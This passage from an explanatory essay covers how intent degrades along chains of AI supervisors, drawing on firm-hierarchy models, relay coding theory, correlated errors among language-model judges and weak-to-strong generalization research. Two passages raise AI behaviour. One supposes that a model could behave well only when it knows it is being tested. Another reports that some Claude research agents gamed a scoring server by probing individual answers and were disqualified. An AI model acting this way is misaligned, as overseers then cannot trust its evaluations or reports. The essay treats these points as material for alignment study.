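The theorem also doesn't give the rate of loss. A yes/no message eventually loses all its information whether the chance of error at each layer is 10% or 1 in 100,000. After ten layers, however, the more accurate chain still carries over 0.99 bits. AI chains are likely to be short enough that this difference matters more than the eventual loss.

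The appendix suggests looking instead for plateaus, stretches of a chain where information barely falls. These must exist because a chain can't lose more information than it starts with. If it starts with 10 bits, at most 20 layers can each lose half a bit or more, so in a chain of 100 layers at least 80 lose less than that. In AI chains, one would expect conditions like "all tests must pass" to still be present on such a plateau, since each layer can copy and check them. A condition that each layer has to interpret for itself, such as "nothing customers would mind", is more likely to have faded before then.

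### Orders passed down the ranks of a firm

The economist Williamson had already used this kind of loss to explain why firms don't grow forever, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). A manager can supervise only so many people, so a growing firm has to add ranks. Williamson assumed that each rank carries out a fraction α < 1 of its superior's intentions, so in a firm with n ranks, a share αⁿ⁻¹ of the owner's intentions reaches the bottom. This is the survival formula, with α in place of 1 − ε.

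If each manager has s subordinates, another rank multiplies the number of production workers by s but multiplies output only by α × s. With s = 5 and α = 0.9, five times as many workers produce 4.5 times as much. The firm also has to pay higher wages at each higher rank. Beyond some number of ranks, growth reduces profit.

Williamson cited experiments by the psychologist Bartlett as evidence that messages degrade. In these experiments, people retold a passage or redrew a picture from the previous person's version. An owl became a recognisable cat after 18 redrawings. Participants could be quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important, so these were silent errors too. But the experiments don't give a value of α for firms. In *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of the later literature, Mookherjee (2009) also notes that the model doesn't explain where the loss comes from.

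*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) added time to the model. In its simulation, a boss needs information from a worker to give good orders, but the quality of the boss's questions depends on what the boss already knows. Random noise garbles the orders, questions and answers. Poor information leads to poor questions, which bring back even poorer information. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, control collapsed suddenly and permanently, and the other two also collapsed when run for longer.

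This is weak evidence that collapse is inevitable. In an earlier version of the model, the quality of the worker's answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions, and no collapse occurred. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn considered this unrealistic and made quality fall faster than in proportion, using an exponent of 1.2. The experiments they cite, in which people distorted a message more when it made less sense to them, don't establish that exponent, and the authors say the model proves nothing. It does show how a single pair of layers can lose control over time if each relies on the other's garbled messages and neither can check them against anything else.

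Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, challenged the idea that loss of control must limit a firm's size. In their model, employees understand the job but would rather not work, and supervisors check on them. The effect on firm size depends on whether employees can tell when someone is watching.

Suppose they can't, and that at a certain wage a 10% chance of a check is enough to make people work 80% of the time. The same wage and chance of a check will make a supervisor work 80% of the time too. A supervisor who works less checks less, but the firm can compensate by giving each supervisor a smaller team. It can repeat this arrangement at every rank, and production workers will work 80% of the time whether there are two ranks above them or twenty. If each rank instead carried out 80% of its superior's intentions, as in Williamson's model,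 about 1% of the original intentions would be left after twenty steps.

If employees know when someone is watching, they work only then. Getting 100 people to work 80% of the time therefore takes 80 person-weeks of supervision every week. The supervisors need just as much supervision, as do their own supervisors, until the owner would have to provide all 80 person-weeks personally, which limits the size of the firm.

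Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject Calvo and Wellisz's result, citing a 1981 mathematical refutation by Camacho and White, but Mookherjee treats the result as sound and describes later variants in which it still holds. In Qian's model, firm size is again limited because output depends on the efforts of all ranks multiplied together. Mookherjee objects that Qian gives no reason why a supervisor's effort should affect output except through the people supervised.

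How fast a message fades in an AI chain depends on what each layer does. If a layer rewrites an instruction, every layer below it works from the rewritten version, so losses multiply as in Williamson's model. Lapses by a layer that only checks work don't have to multiply, provided that the layer knows what the principal wanted. Calvo and Wellisz assume that it does. Surprise checks against the tests, however many, would have missed the engineer's lost column, because the tests were already the wrong standard.

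Their result also requires that the system under supervision can't tell when it is being checked. An AI model that can distinguish a test from real use could behave well only during tests, like an employee who works only while someone is watching. Finally, their model assumes that supervisors report honestly. Mookherjee describes an example by Datta in which supervisors and workers can collude to hide poor work, and the main safeguard is that audits at successive ranks may contradict each other. Such contradictions become less likely as the firm grows, so its size is again limited.

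## When can a long chain keep the message?

If each of ten layers misreads a yes/no answer 10% of the time, the final answer matches the original only 55% of the time. This chain is a badly designed communication system because each layer receives the answer once, passes it on once and can't detect a mistake. Engineers who build radio relays and computer networks face the same steady loss and know several ways to avoid it, but each depends on a condition that a chain of AI systems may not meet.

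### Relays that remove errors before passing the message on

Suppose every layer sends several copies of the answer. The next layer still misreads each copy 10% of the time, but it takes a majority vote and sends new copies of the winning answer. If the errors are independent, three copies reduce the error per layer from 10% to 2.8%, and nine copies reduce it to 0.09%.

| Copies sent at each layer | Agreement after 10 layers | After 100 | After 1,000 |
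|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 78% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 99% | 92% | 58% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |

Increasing the number of copies from 9 to 15 makes the error per layer about 26 times smaller, so a chain can be about 26 times as long and just as reliable. The number of copies therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

Repetition is still wasteful, since 15 transmissions carry one bit. A better code packs many bits into one long block. Each relay collects the whole block, works out which message it most likely came from and encodes that message again. With a 10% error rate, one link has a capacity of 0.53 bits per use, and long blocks can get arbitrarily close to that rate. Because every relay removes the errors before they build up, the whole chain can run at the capacity of its weakest link, however many links it has.

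This requires blocks long enough for the chain. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Capacity Scalability of Line Networks with Batched Codes*, work out how the rate depends on block length for a broad family of codes over L noisy links:

| Blocks that the relays use | Bits per use that reach the end |
|---|---|
| Unlimited length | Up to the capacity of the weakest link |
| Length and content both grow with ln L | Any constant rate below capacity, if the links are identical |
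| Length grows with ln L, content stays fixed | Falls in proportion to 1/ln L |
| Fixed length | Falls exponentially with L |

Yang and colleagues credit the second row to Niesen, Fragouli and Tuninetti. Repeating a single answer belongs in the third row, because each block gets longer but still carries one bit.

Yang and Wang (2020), in *Upper Bound Scalability on Achievable Rates of Batched Codes for Line Networks*, give a short argument for the last row, using links that sometimes leave a visible blank. If a link blanks each symbol with probability ε, it blanks a whole block of N symbols with probability εᴺ. A single blank block anywhere in the chain stops everything, so the block can get through only with probability

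(1 − εᴺ)ᴸ.

With ε = 10% and blocks of three, the message has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 links and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. No relay, however capable, can recover a lost message, because it received nothing to recover it from.

Gaussian noise has the same effect. In *Information Loss due to Finite Block Length in a Gaussian Line Network*, Subramanian, Vellambi and Land (2013) prove that with a fixed block length, the upper bound on the information shrinks by at least a constant factor at every link. They limit the strength of every message. If only the average strength were limited, rare, very strong signals could slow the loss.

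The exponential fall has one exception, which is a channel whose *zero-error capacity* is above zero. This capacity is the highest rate at which the channel can carry messages with no chance of confusing them. Relays with a fixed amount of memory can sustain any rate below it over a chain of any length. If the capacity is zero, as it is for the yes/no channel and for channels that leave blanks, blocks of fixed length carry almost nothing as the chain grows. An AI layer that never confuses two very different requests has a positive zero-error capacity, so only the finer distinctions between requests need coding.

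Long blocks also add delay, because a relay that waits for a whole block holds up every relay after it. *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying* (Ling and Scarlett, 2021) shows that most relays don't have to wait. In its scheme, three relays in four forward each bit without voting. The rest vote over blocks of 3, 9, 27 bits and so on, with each block size used by a quarter as many relays as the size before it.

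To prove this, suppose a block at one level fails with probability at most 1/48 on its way to the next relay of that level. A block of the next size up consists of three such blocks, each of which crosses four such stretches and so fails with probability at most 4/48. The larger block fails only if at least two of the three do, which has probability at most 3 × (4/48)² = 1/48. The failure probability therefore stays at or below 1/48 however long the chain gets. The waiting times over m links add up to at most 4m steps, so the bit moves at a steady speed. Noisier links need extra repetition, which slows the bit by a constant factor.

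Chen and Wang (2026) write in *On the Information Velocity over a Tandem of Erasure Channels* that nobody knows the best possible speed for yes/no links, even for one bit. For links that leave visible blanks, they found the best speed for messages of many bits, provided that the number of bits grows more slowly than the square root of the number of links. The sender leaves enough time between bits that they don't overtake one another, and each relay just repeats the last bit it received. Such simple relays are enough because they can always tell a blank from a bit.

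### Copied words and their interpretation

AI systems can copy text almost perfectly. A file can pass through a thousand programs without a single character changing. A checksum, which is a short number computed from the file's contents, will reveal almost any damage. If the assistant in the export job attaches the engineer's message to its instruction, and every later layer does the same, the last layer has exactly what the engineer typed.

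But copying protects only the message X. The engineer's intent U entered the chain through the typed request, and no code can restore what the request left out. The last layer must also decide what the words mean in its particular case. A relay can repair a garbled block because it has a codebook that lists every message the sender might have sent, but no such list exists of what the engineer might have meant by "without changing anything that customers see".

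Copying the original request reduces how many times the chain has to interpret it. If each of ten layers interprets the version above it and gets a yes/no distinction wrong 10% of the time, 0.008 bits survive, compared with 0.53 bits if nine layers pass on the original and only the tenth interprets it.

Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models is an example of text that a developer can copy. The company published the current version in January 2026, announced it in *Claude's new constitution*, and uses it in training. It could give the same text to the model that writes training examples, the model that grades answers and the successors of both, so the wording could still be identical after ten generations.

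The interpretation of Anthropic's constitution could change a great deal along the chain even if the text stayed identical. When aims conflict, the constitution generally puts safety first, which it defines as not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. An AI grader must decide what counts as "appropriate" in cases that the writers didn't foresee. If it reads the word slightly more narrowly than Anthropic meant, its scores will train that reading into the next model, which may later grade a successor.

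The January version replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A firm rule works rather like a well-chosen codeword, because there are few ways to mistake it for another rule. An explanation adds redundancy, since a model that misreads an instruction may notice that its reading doesn't fit the reason given. But it also leaves more to the model's judgement, so two models could apply it differently. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by having several generations of models grade the same cases against the same text, then comparing each generation's verdicts with its writers' own.

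### Several judges at each layer

In AI supervision, the "copies" in a majority vote usually come from several judges who assess the same thing. Three independent judges who each err 10% of the time reach the wrong majority verdict with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

With three judges voting at each of ten layers, the final verdict agrees with the principal 78% of the time and carries 0.24 bits, compared with 55% and 0.008 bits for one judge per layer. The judges have to vote at every layer. Three separate ten-layer chains with a single vote at the end also use 30 judges, but they reach only 58% agreement, because each chain is close to guessing by then.

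Shared errors remove this gain. In a simple model, the three judges make one common judgement in a share s of cases and judge independently in the rest. Each judgement, common or independent, is wrong 10% of the time. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then s, and the vote is wrong with probability 0.1s + 0.028(1 − s).

| Correlation between judges' errors | Error of a three-judge vote | Agreement after ten layers |
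|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 5.7% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 7.1% | 61% |
| 1 | 10% | 55% |

Adding judges can't solve the problem. With a correlation of 0.4 in this model, even an unlimited number of judges would be wrong in the 4% of cases where the common judgement is wrong.

Language models' errors are correlated to about this degree. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Each of the 1,000 pairs in the main test had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

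k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs, compared with an expected 0.02% for independent judges.

Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Two models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than two from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs were all of models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators would amount to four to six independent votes, although this treats the annotators as interchangeable.

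Some of these sentence pairs have no clear answer, so part of the "error" is a difference of opinion. Differences of opinion can't be the whole explanation, because the panel still amounted to only two independent votes on a test of 1,000 answer comparisons with fixed correct choices. The study covers only classification and choices between two answers, and newer models now outperform those on the panel. Judges of long reports or code might differ more from one another.

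Larger comparisons support this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for those similarities. As models improve, each judge makes fewer mistakes, but a vote among judges may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

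Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade others, treating the judge's own answers as correct. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also marked down more accurate models for correct answers that differed from their own. Such a judge's grades are therefore least informative on the questions it gets wrong, where the supervising layer most needs correction.

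The pattern persists in more recent tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for the study's interpretation that the group "knows" the answer, since 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right one about 99% of the time.

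Even judges with independent errors can't recover a distinction that the layer above them has dropped, such as the engineer's condition about what customers see. They would need another source of information about what the engineer wanted.

### What the receiver already knows

A message can be shorter if its receiver already knows part of it. Let K be the receiver's side information. To identify the intent exactly, the chain must carry an average of at least

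H(U|K) = H(U) − I(U;K)

bits. Suppose the engineer makes one of 1,024 equally likely requests. A receiver that knows nothing else needs 10 bits. If its knowledge of the company has already narrowed the possibilities to eight equally likely ones, it needs 3.

In 1973, David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved that the sender generally doesn't need a list of the remaining eight to decide which 3 bits to send. In *Slepian–Wolf coding*, the sender sorts the possible messages into groups and sends only the label of the group containing the actual message. The receiver picks the message in that group that fits what it already knows.

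For example, suppose the requests are numbered from 0 to 1,023, and the receiver always knows a run of eight consecutive numbers that contains the right one. The engineer wants request 405. The sender divides 405 by 8 and sends the remainder, 5, which takes 3 bits. If the receiver's run is 400 to 407, or 403 to 410, only 405 leaves a remainder of 5. The sender doesn't need to know which run the receiver has, because any eight consecutive numbers have eight different remainders.

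Slepian and Wolf's general result covers looser relationships between U and K. By encoding many messages together, the sender can get arbitrarily close to H(U|K) bits per message, with an arbitrarily small chance of error. But the sender needs to know how U and K tend to be related, or it might put two messages that the receiver can't tell apart into the same group.

People use a similar shortcut whenever they write "the usual format" or "don't break anything". The shortcut can fail when the receiver's background knowledge is wrong. Suppose the receiver believes that the request lies between 410 and 417. It receives the same remainder, 5, and confidently concludes that the engineer wants request 413. The error is silent because every layer copied the 3 bits correctly. The full 10 bits would have revealed that the request was outside the range the receiver expected. A short instruction saves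 effort when the layers share accurate background knowledge, but it removes the redundancy that could reveal when they don't.

Side information also changes what the data processing inequality limits. The total that a receiver knows about the intent, from its message Y and its background K together, is

I(U;Y,K) = I(U;K) + I(U;Y|K).

Losses in the chain affect only the last term. Even if the message arrives completely garbled, the receiver keeps I(U;K). This is one reason a model can do better than the labels it learns from, as in experiments on weak-to-strong training.

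Pretraining may give a model much of the side information it needs about general values, but not a private fact or a decision the engineer makes this afternoon. When a request depends on these, I(U;K) may be close to zero, and the chain has to carry nearly every bit. A chain may therefore look very reliable in tests of common-sense values and still fail to convey what is specific to one principal.

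### Going back to the source

A layer that can consult the source again breaks the Markov condition, so the information it holds can rise.

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, applies this idea to debates between copies of a language model. The source is a set of documents E, and Oᵗ is everything the agents wrote in round t. If the agents read the documents only at the start, and afterwards respond only to what they wrote in the round before, then

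E → O⁰ → O¹ → O² → …

is a Markov chain, and the information about the documents can't rise from one round to the next. If each round instead keeps everything from the last one and adds something new from the documents, it can't fall.

A round that merges different outputs into one, as a vote or a summary does, loses no information if it leaves an ideal reader's beliefs unchanged. Shin also concludes that such a merge must always lose information, which goes too far. For example, a summary might turn "the trial found no effect" and "the drug did nothing in the trial" into the same sentence, and a reader would still learn just as much about the trial.

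To test the theory, Shin had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judge 300 scientific claims against evidence from research abstracts in 16 different setups. A scoring program split each piece of reasoning into single claims and checked whether any passage in the evidence supported each one. The score runs from 0 to 1, and an unsupported claim gets 0.

| Setup | Evidence-support score | Correct verdicts |
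|---|---|---|
| One answer without discussion | 0.349 | 58.8% |
| Debate | 0.200 | 51.7% |
| Debate with document retrieval | 0.204 | 49.4% |
| Self-questioning without re-reading | 0.308 | 35.3% |
| Questioning with re-reading of the evidence | 0.343 | 48.2% |
| Debate that outputs only a vote | 0.006 | 53.6% |

The debate in the second row kept 88% of the single answer's accuracy but lost 43% of its evidence support, so checking only the verdicts would have missed most of the loss. The fairest test of fresh access is the comparison between the two kinds of questioning. Re-reading raised the score from 0.308 to 0.343 and the share of correct verdicts from 35.3% to 48.2%.

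However, fresh access did not make the longer process better than a single answer. Re-reading only brought the evidence score back to about where it started, and the verdicts were still less accurate. Access alone was also not enough, since debate with document retrieval scored about the same as debate without it. In the re-reading setup, the system had to answer each question using only newly retrieved passages, without seeing the original claim or its own earlier reasoning. This restriction may have mattered as much as the access, because it kept earlier mistakes from influencing the new answer.

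The experiment also provides little evidence about long chains. About 90% of the re-reading runs stopped after one round of questions, so they barely tested whether information builds up over many rounds. The benefit of re-reading did not appear in a repeat with 1,000 claims from Wikipedia. In that version the model wrote its own "evidence" instead of retrieving it, so the system had no outside source to return to.

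Shin acknowledges that the score does not measure mutual information. The vote scored 0.006, but a bare verdict contains almost no claims for the program to check, so it would score near zero even if it were always right. In one debate format, the score fell from 0.156 in the first round to 0.125 in the fourth, then rose to 0.131 in the fifth. The score can rise because it is based on the wording of the answers, whereas mutual information cannot rise in a closed chain. The results are therefore consistent with the theorem but do not test it directly.

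A later layer in a chain of AI supervisors can go back to the principal's original message or to the principal. Reading the message avoids the errors of the layers in between, but it doesn't reveal anything the message left out. The principal can supply that information.

Asking the principal one question can improve agreement more than many rounds of voting. With three independent judges voting at each of ten layers, agreement on the yes/no answer is 78%. If the last layer asks the engineer and misunderstands the reply 10% of the time, agreement is 90%. The engineer can't answer a question about every step, so the layers have to choose what to ask. That is difficult after a silent error. In the export job, the second model would have had to compare its instruction with the engineer's own words to notice that it needed to ask.

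## Can a strong model learn more than its weak supervisor's labels say?

Side information can make a model more accurate than the labels it learns from. When a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor, researchers call it *weak-to-strong generalization*. They study it because people may soon have to supervise models whose work they can't reliably check.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI, with a small model in the role of the people:

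1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
2. They train a larger, pretrained model on those labels alone. This model is the student.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

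(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A student scores 0 if it is only as accurate as its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling model, which learned from correct answers. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap and scores 0.5.

This score measures the share of the accuracy gap recovered, not the share of information. If the questions are balanced and the errors symmetric, the three models' answers carry 0.12, 0.28 and 0.53 bits per question, so the student recovers only 39% of the gap in bits. The score also does not reflect the size of the gap, since accuracies of 88%, 89% and 90% would give one half too.

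### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest.

| Task | What the student has to judge | Gap recovered with plain training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Yes/no questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and so on | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
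| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when supervisor and student are close in size |
| Reward modelling | Which of several chatbot answers people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

A *reward model* learns to predict people's preferences and then grades another model's answers during RLHF. Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to judging what a principal wants, and it had the worst result.

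The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, whereas a student that is always right would agree exactly that often. On the reward modelling task, when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on that task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

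To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, a term in the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made small students slightly worse. For reward modelling, they first trained the student on the text of the chats without any preferences, which raised the share recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

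### Safety, toxicity and research by Claude

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) repeated the experiment on tasks closer to the values developers want models to have. In the safety task, a model had to recognise unsafe prompts. In the toxicity task, it had to continue a sentence, and an automatic classifier scored how offensive the result was, so lower scores are better.

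| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Safety, with several supervisors voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 17% |
| Toxicity | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 63% |

For toxicity, the student recovered 63% of the gap by Ye and colleagues' own formula. The 37% they report is the share that remained. Voting made the student slightly more accurate but lowered the share recovered, because the supervisors improved by more than the student did. The student also beat its supervisor at judging whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. All the models were GPT-1 or small versions of GPT-2, so the study is weak evidence of how current models would do.

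The largest reported gain on preferences came from research by AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, recovered 97% for about $18,000.

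One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and combines its label with the student's own leaning. Suppose the supervisor prefers answer A and is right 60% of the time on such examples, while the student, before seeing the label, gives B an 80% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the odds of B against A are

(0.8 × 0.4) : (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 : 0.12,

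so B is better with a probability of about 73%, and the method overrules the label. Lang and Forré's proposal for correcting human feedback rests on the same idea, that a learner who knows how a channel fails can undo part of the damage.

However, the agents also got information from the correct answers, not just the weak labels. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time a server used the correct answers to calculate the gap recovered and showed them the score. Some agents worked out individual answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking which version scored higher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up. But even agents that did not game the set-up used the score to decide which methods to keep, and nobody can compute such a score for work that people can't judge.

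The methods partly carried over to tasks the agents hadn't worked on. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in checking maths answers and 47% in checking code. The second best recovered 75% in maths but made the student worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by only half a point, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, a student that gave A and B equal chances would accept the supervisor's label. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model would have found stronger preferences, since they had scored only its choice of a single letter.

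Anthropic has since had Claude autonomously train models to do better on public benchmarks for alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These benchmarks also provide a score to aim for.

### Choosing among concepts the student already has

If a weak supervisor is right 75% of the time, each label carries only 0.19 bits about the right answer, but the student's answers can carry far more. Weak-to-strong generalization may therefore seem to contradict the data processing inequality.

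Suppose the student already has 1,024 concepts of what makes an answer good, one of which is the principal's, and any two of them disagree on half of all questions. If a quarter of the supervisor's labels are wrong and its errors are independent, the principal's concept matches about 75% of the labels and each of the others about 50%. After 200 labels, the concept that matches best is the principal's with over 99.9% probability. The student can then use it to answer every question as the principal would.

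The inequality still holds because the labels only had to identify the right concept out of 1,024. That takes 10 bits, and 200 labels at 0.19 bits each can carry up to 38 bits. The student then used the concept to answer new questions. Pretraining gave the student side information, and the inequality limits only what the labels add to it.

One of Burns and colleagues' tests is consistent with this. They used correct answers to train a linear classifier on a model's activations, to see how easily the right concept could be read off. The classifier was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate after the model had trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. The weak labels had made the right concept easier to read off, despite their errors.

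Systematic errors are much harder to overcome. Suppose the supervisor approves code whenever the tests pass, the principal cares about what customers see, and the two standards agree 75% of the time. If "the tests pass" is also one of the student's concepts, it matches every label, while the principal's standard matches only 75% of them. The student therefore learns the supervisor's standard, and more labels make that choice more certain. The student recovers none of the gap, even though the supervisor is as accurate as before.

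### Gains from disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a guarantee for tasks in which a model predicts a number. Let d be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then

d(student, truth) ≤ d(supervisor, truth) − d(student, supervisor).

The last term is the *misfit*, the disagreement that remains after the student has fitted the labels as well as it can. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

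The proof is geometric and treats each possible set of predictions as a point. The student can reach some region of points, and training takes it to the point in that region closest to the supervisor. The proof assumes that the region contains the truth and is *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The angle at the student between the directions to the supervisor and to the truth must then be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, the student could take a short step towards the truth, stay in the region and get closer to the supervisor, so it would not have been at the closest point. Because the angle is at least 90 degrees, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them, which is the inequality.

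Convexity holds when training adjusts only the student's last linear layer, but generally fails when it changes the whole network. Later work loosens the mathematical conditions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification, provided the student minimises the reverse of the usual divergence from the supervisor. Where convexity fails, they average many final layers, such as 100, and the result has an error term that shrinks as the number of layers grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) removes the convexity assumption.

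For intent, the more important assumption is that the student can express the truth using what it learned in pretraining. This is plausible for values like honesty, and even for a rule like "keep this column", which any capable model can represent. But the student may be able to express the supervisor's mistake just as well. If the supervisor's labels depend only on whether the tests pass, a student that can represent "the tests pass" will fit them perfectly. The misfit will then be zero, and the theorem won't guarantee any gain. The guarantee is useful against mistakes too irregular for the student to reproduce, but a misunderstanding of intent may be simple enough to learn.

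If the student can't represent the truth exactly, the bound gains an extra error term, and a large misfit may no longer mean an improvement. If a company's student disagrees with the supervisor, the company can't tell from the disagreement alone which is closer to what the principal wants.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student's error can be higher or lower than its supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training reduces this disagreement, and so also reduces how much the student can improve on its supervisor. In an experiment on choosing the less harmful of two replies, training for more rounds pulled the students' accuracy down towards their supervisor's. GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, ended up less accurate than the smallest version, which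 had supervised it and scored 90.95%.

Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the questions where it is 80% confident. As the student comes to agree with the supervisor, its calibration error approaches the supervisor's. A student that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor will also be overconfident, so its confidence will give the next layer less warning of its mistakes.

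### The right concept, badly carried out

A supervisor may know what the principal wants but be bad at doing it. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, treat a strong model as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as different personas. In their framework, alignment means shifting the mixture to the concept the principal wants. The weak supervisor demonstrates that concept, but its examples contain errors.

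In their main experiment, the principal wants answers in the voice of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon 7B, a small model, replies in a pirate's voice that it was John Wayne, when it was Paul Newman. The student, GPT-3.5, should learn the voice without the factual errors, but plain training on such answers taught it both. Before this training, GPT-3.5 could list words that rhyme with "instruct". Afterwards, it only said in a pirate's voice that it would be instructing the user to find some.

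Somerstep and colleagues prove that plain training can't avoid this in their model. Let b₁ be the supervisor's bias, b₂ the original strong model's bias, and η how strongly training holds the student to its original behaviour. The student's average squared error is then at least

(b₁² + η² b₂²) / (1 + η)².

The student takes on all of the supervisor's bias when η = 0 and keeps all of its own when η is very large. If both biases are 1, the best compromise is η = 1, where the floor is still 0.5 because averaging the two models doesn't eliminate their error.

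Their alternative, *refinement*, is to show the original strong model a few of the supervisor's examples, have it answer the training questions again, and train the student on the new answers. The strong model picks up the voice from the examples and supplies the facts itself, so the pirate-voiced answer now names Paul Newman.

They also tested a substitute for the confidence loss, training GPT-4o-mini on both the supervisor's answer and its own to every question. GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 10 for content and style. The two methods scored as follows on a set of factual questions, with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor.

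| Method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Supervisor's answers plus the student's own | 7.92 | 2.38 |

Training the student to favor its own answers preserved its knowledge but lost most of what the principal had asked for. The confidence loss did so well on the OpenAI language tasks because the student's own answers were already close to the truth. When the principal wants something the student would not do by default, favoring those answers moves the student away from the request.

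Somerstep and colleagues also object that a student should have to beat the original strong model, not just its supervisor. The student in the first example reached 80%, which recovered half of the gap between its supervisor's 70% and the ceiling of 90%. But if the strong model would have scored 85% without any weak labels, the training made it worse.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that refinement is also limited, because the strong model generally remains somewhat unsure which concept the examples demonstrate. If it assigns 90% probability to the pirate persona and 10% to its ordinary one, about a tenth of the refined answers will be in the ordinary voice. Generating more of these answers doesn't help, because they contain the same mixture. In the 2024 analysis, this error shrinks exponentially with the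 number of examples in the prompt, but it needn't reach zero for any finite number.

The 2025 paper describes an idealised procedure that converges on the right behaviour as data grows. It separates the outputs of the strong model and the supervisor into concepts, then replaces each of the supervisor's concepts with the strong model's nearest equivalent. In a small test with the pirate task, a rough version of this procedure taught the persona without reducing accuracy. Somerstep and colleagues say the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

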